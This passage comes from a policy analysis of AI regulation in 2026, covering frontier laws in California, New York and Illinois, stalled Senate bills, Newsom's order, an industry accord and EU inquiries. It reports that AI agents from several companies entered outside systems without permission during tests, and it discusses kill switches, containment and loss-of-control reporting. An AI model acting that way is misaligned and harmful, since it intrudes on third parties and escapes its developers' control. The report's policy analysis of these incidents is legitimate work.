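| New York, RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025 | Published framework, incident reports | None |
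| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed, July 2026 | Similar to the laws in California and New York | Yearly, from 2028 |

Legislators can evidently pass a frontier law without a vivid incident. California's legislature approved SB 1047 before almost anyone had heard of Setzer, so a general suspicion of AI companies caused by chatbot deaths may not be the explanation. Expert advice, existing drafts and a willingness to accept less were enough to get a law. The first two laws lacked the parts of SB 1047 that companies most disliked. Illinois restored one of those parts, also without an incident, but not every state could have done so, because the White House had stopped frontier bills in several Republican states that spring.

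The Illinois law also changes the argument that chatbot laws will train auditors. Illinois requires frontier audits starting in 2028, while California's companion chatbot companies have until January 2029 to complete their first child safety audits. Some audit firms may therefore learn by auditing frontier developers first, then apply that experience to chatbots.

### The break-ins and the September debate

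During tests in 2026, AI agents from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, entered real outside systems without permission. The companies began disclosing these incidents that summer.

The disclosures only partly fit the usual definition of a focusing event, because the companies knew first and could choose when to speak, and nobody died. But outsiders had suffered an intrusion, unlike in laboratory tests where a model misbehaves and harms no one. Public alarm rose most sharply in early September, more than a month after Anthropic's first disclosure, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the company. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident the next day.

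Coxon gave the story a named witness and a decision that anyone could understand, which catastrophic risk had usually lacked. It is hard to say how much either the resignation or the break-ins would have mattered alone. AI researchers had resigned with warnings before, to much less effect.

In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and promised outside evaluators access to the company's systems. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but made no similar promise. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, and three days later it said it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

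Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The suit may fail, but competitors who voluntarily agree to improve their products more slowly take a legal risk that they would not face if a statute required them all to do it.

People also disagreed about what the incidents meant. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observed that the AI safety community largely saw the incidents as a crisis of alignment, the problem of getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend. The two proposed a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. The disagreement matters for law because limits on developing models make sense if the main fault lies in the models, but stricter containment rules might be enough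 if it lies in careless testing.

### The accord and the blocked Senate bills

President Trump at first called the warnings a "hoax", and Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could police themselves. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in mid-September neither party had agreed on a plan or, in some cases, even on whether Congress needed to act. Republican senators barely discussed the subject at their weekly policy lunch.

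On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord on frontier safety. The companies promised to set up safety controls and oversight teams of their own, bring in outside auditors and have an independent committee review the results. This was a large concession from Trump, who had dismissed the danger two weeks earlier, but Lau and colleagues describe the accord as voluntary. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had warned that model tests were poorly supervised, and that executives had put the release schedule first.

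The accord includes the audits that California's legislators had dropped from SB 53 a year earlier. A company that has publicly accepted audits will find it harder to argue that a law requiring them is unworkable, though it can argue that the law is no longer necessary.

Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. One, by Republican John Kennedy of Louisiana, would have required developers of advanced AI to build in an emergency shutoff (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sponsored the other. Two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, did pass the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), so lack of time was not the only obstacle. A bill on frontier AI has committed opponents, and a single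 objection was enough to block fast-tracking.

Talks on a Senate bill also stalled. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had almost lost its chance to act before the midterm elections. Two weeks later Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who had been negotiating a bill for the Senate Commerce Committee, both said that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. The break-ins had made the subject urgent, but lawmakers still disagreed over preemption. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

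Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further in September, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the list of traits would cover existing products. In November Casar named a narrower goal for the next Congress, a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The full ban has no visible route to passage, but it may make a mandatory audit seem moderate, much as AB 1064 was the stricter alternative when Newsom signed SB 243.

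### Newsom's change of mind

On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order telling two agencies to recommend by 16 November how California could require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of the companies' safety frameworks and a "kill switch" for emergencies (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order also told the agencies to consider expanding incident reporting to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, contained a shutdown requirement and yearly audits.

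That last item is most clearly a response to the break-ins. Under SB 53, California's frontier law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and some deception by a model counts even without an injury. An agent that entered another company's systems and hurt nobody could fall outside both categories. SB 53 had been in force for months when the most widely discussed frontier incidents became public, but it may not have required the companies to report them.

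The agencies' 85-page report came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out its main proposals:

- The state would set baseline safety standards, which companies now largely choose for themselves.
- Independent testers would examine models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
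- The state could cap recursive self-improvement.

The report advises against imposing the cap immediately and would let the state impose it once automated research created a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, quotes that advice and objects that by the time the danger is clear, it may be too late. Officials would still have to recognise a catastrophe before it happens, which is the problem frontier laws were supposed to solve.

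Other safety groups, including the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, welcomed the recommendations. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the report "sharp and tightly focused on the most important things" (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). On 1 December Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills based on the report, and that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for the proposed laws. He wanted a special session of the legislature because laws passed in one can take effect immediately. The decision on whether to call one will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January and has promised to move quickly on standards, verification, incident reports and shutdown authority (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom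 moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).

The four-part test used earlier for the Exxon Valdez gives a fairly clear result here. The kill switch and the audits date from 2024, so the break-ins did not create them. The wider reporting duty makes most sense as a response to the break-ins. Governor Newsom had vetoed a similar bill but changed his position within weeks of the incidents, which suggests they influenced him. But New York and Illinois had passed frontier laws without any such event. The break-ins best explain the timing and Newsom's change of mind.

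Politics may also partly explain why Newsom acted. He was about to leave office, many people expected him to run for president, and he released the recommendations in Washington with an attack on Trump's record. He bristled when a questioner suggested that the planned order was meant to influence Becerra. But he could have picked a fight with Trump over AI at any time since Trump's December 2025 order, and he revived the kill switch only after the break-ins had alarmed the public.

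### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission could already act under the EU's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

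Some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such testing outside the act. If they are right, the Commission will have strong powers over finished products but little say over testing, when these incidents occurred. Even so, the act gave officials powers they could use as soon as an incident occurred, as older communications laws did when officials moved against Grok in January.

### Speed, force and breadth

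The table compares this response with three earlier ones. It counts days from Garcia's lawsuit, the suspension of the main X account that posted images of Taylor Swift, the Reuters report on Grok, and Anthropic's first disclosure.

| Starting point | An early official response | Did it bind companies? | Statute so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia's lawsuit, 22 October 2024 | SB 243 introduced, 100 days | No | New York's first companion law, 199 days |
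| Swift images, 25 January 2024 | DEFIANCE Act introduced, 5 days | No | DEFIANCE Act still not law |
| Grok images, 3 January 2026 | Indonesia blocks Grok, 7 days | Yes, temporarily | No federal law |
| Break-ins, 30 July 2026 | Newsom's order to agencies, 50 days | No | None after 128 days |

Lawmaking on frontier AI does not look especially slow on this measure. At the same point after Garcia's lawsuit, SB 243 was a month-old bill and New York's law was a budget proposal. California's legislature finished its 2026 session on 31 August, a month after Anthropic's first disclosure, so an ordinary bill prompted by the break-ins could not have become law that year.

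The break-ins have so far led to fewer binding laws than the chatbot deaths and sexual deepfakes. Families can sue under SB 243, and publishing a sexual deepfake is a federal crime, but no American government has yet placed a new legal duty on a frontier developer because of the break-ins. The firmest action in the United States has come from the companies, above all OpenAI's pause in training, which OpenAI can end whenever it likes. X could likewise have lifted its restrictions on Grok at any time.

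The proposals, however, are much broader than the chatbot and deepfake laws. Most chatbot laws cover one kind of product and focus on children, and the federal deepfake law covers one kind of image. The September debate was about whether companies should keep building more powerful models at all. That breadth is probably one reason nothing has passed. A crisis hotline costs a chatbot company very little, while a state power to halt development would affect the future of every company that signed the accord.

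### Beyond the last incident

Lawmakers could still repeat the mistake of preparing for the previous disaster. Several federal bills focus on stopping an agent that has escaped. Kennedy's bill would require an emergency shutoff. A bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require a kill switch in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

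A kill switch is useful against an agent that runs on its developer's computers. It does much less once someone has stolen a model or downloaded a public copy, and it cannot take back weapon instructions that a user has already received. A terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen poses a catastrophic risk even if the developer never loses control of the chatbot.

Other proposals would cover such a case. The bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make large developers publish frameworks that address catastrophic risk generally. The California report's plan for state standards and independent testing could apply equally to weapons and runaway agents if the standards included both. Both approaches, like the kill switch, predate the disclosures. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a federal blueprint,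 published by OpenAI, that called for severe-risk evaluations and outside audits. The paper warned that these depended on certified assessors and methods that did not yet exist, including measures of recursive self-improvement and loss of control. The break-ins increased support for such tests, but the tests are still as hard to design.

California did adopt one measure against a different catastrophe when Newsom signed AB 1864 on 30 September. The law requires companies that make genetic material to order to verify their customers and check what they send out. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) mentions polio and Ebola as examples. The legislature had passed the bill by the end of August, so the September panic had little to do with it. No famous incident prompted the law, and it addresses a danger that a kill switch would not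 prevent.

### Links to child safety

Some of the same people work on both chatbot harms and frontier AI. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the sponsors of the GUARD Act, pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their frontier bill. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control. The two senators had introduced a testing bill of this design in September 2025, about a month before the GUARD Act, so their work together on frontier AI appears to predate their work on companion chatbots rather than grow out of it.

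In California, Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on the two auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405 and helped write Adam's Law. The Government Operations Agency, which will keep the registry of auditors, also led work on the November report. The authors and offices overlap, but the agency got its role from the auditing laws, not from a chatbot law.

The four outside experts who advised on the report specialise in technology policy, law and governance. None came from a children's group, and most of the supporters Newsroom America quotes are AI safety and policy organisations. Parents had backed Utah's combined bill earlier in the year but played no comparable public role in California's response to the break-ins.

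Florida may provide a stronger link. It sued OpenAI in June over harm linked to ChatGPT's users, and by September it was trying to stop the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If a court agreed, Florida would have used its experience with chatbot harms to restrain frontier development directly. Such an order would be hard to get, and a judge might well leave the question to legislators.

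Child safety measures kept advancing after the disclosures. The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA six days after Anthropic's first disclosure, and California's legislature passed Adam's Law at the end of August. Newsom signed it with the other children's bills on 10 September, the day after Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident, and ordered the work on frontier rules eight days later. On 30 September he also approved new rules on deepfakes and the misuse of people's likenesses. He vetoed a bill to restrict replacing mental health workers with AI, along with several other bills backed by labour unions, but nothing connects that veto with the break-ins. In October eight states sued OpenAI, and Hochul signed New York's second companion law.

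These examples are weaker evidence than they appear, because most of the bills were nearly finished when the alarm began, and signing a bill takes a governor little time. The GUARD Act and the DEFIANCE Act made no visible progress in the autumn, but both had stalled well before the disclosures, so the break-ins cannot have caused the original delay. Bills introduced in 2027 will be a better test, because California legislators will then have to divide their time in a new session between chatbots and the frontier proposals that Becerra has promised to pursue.
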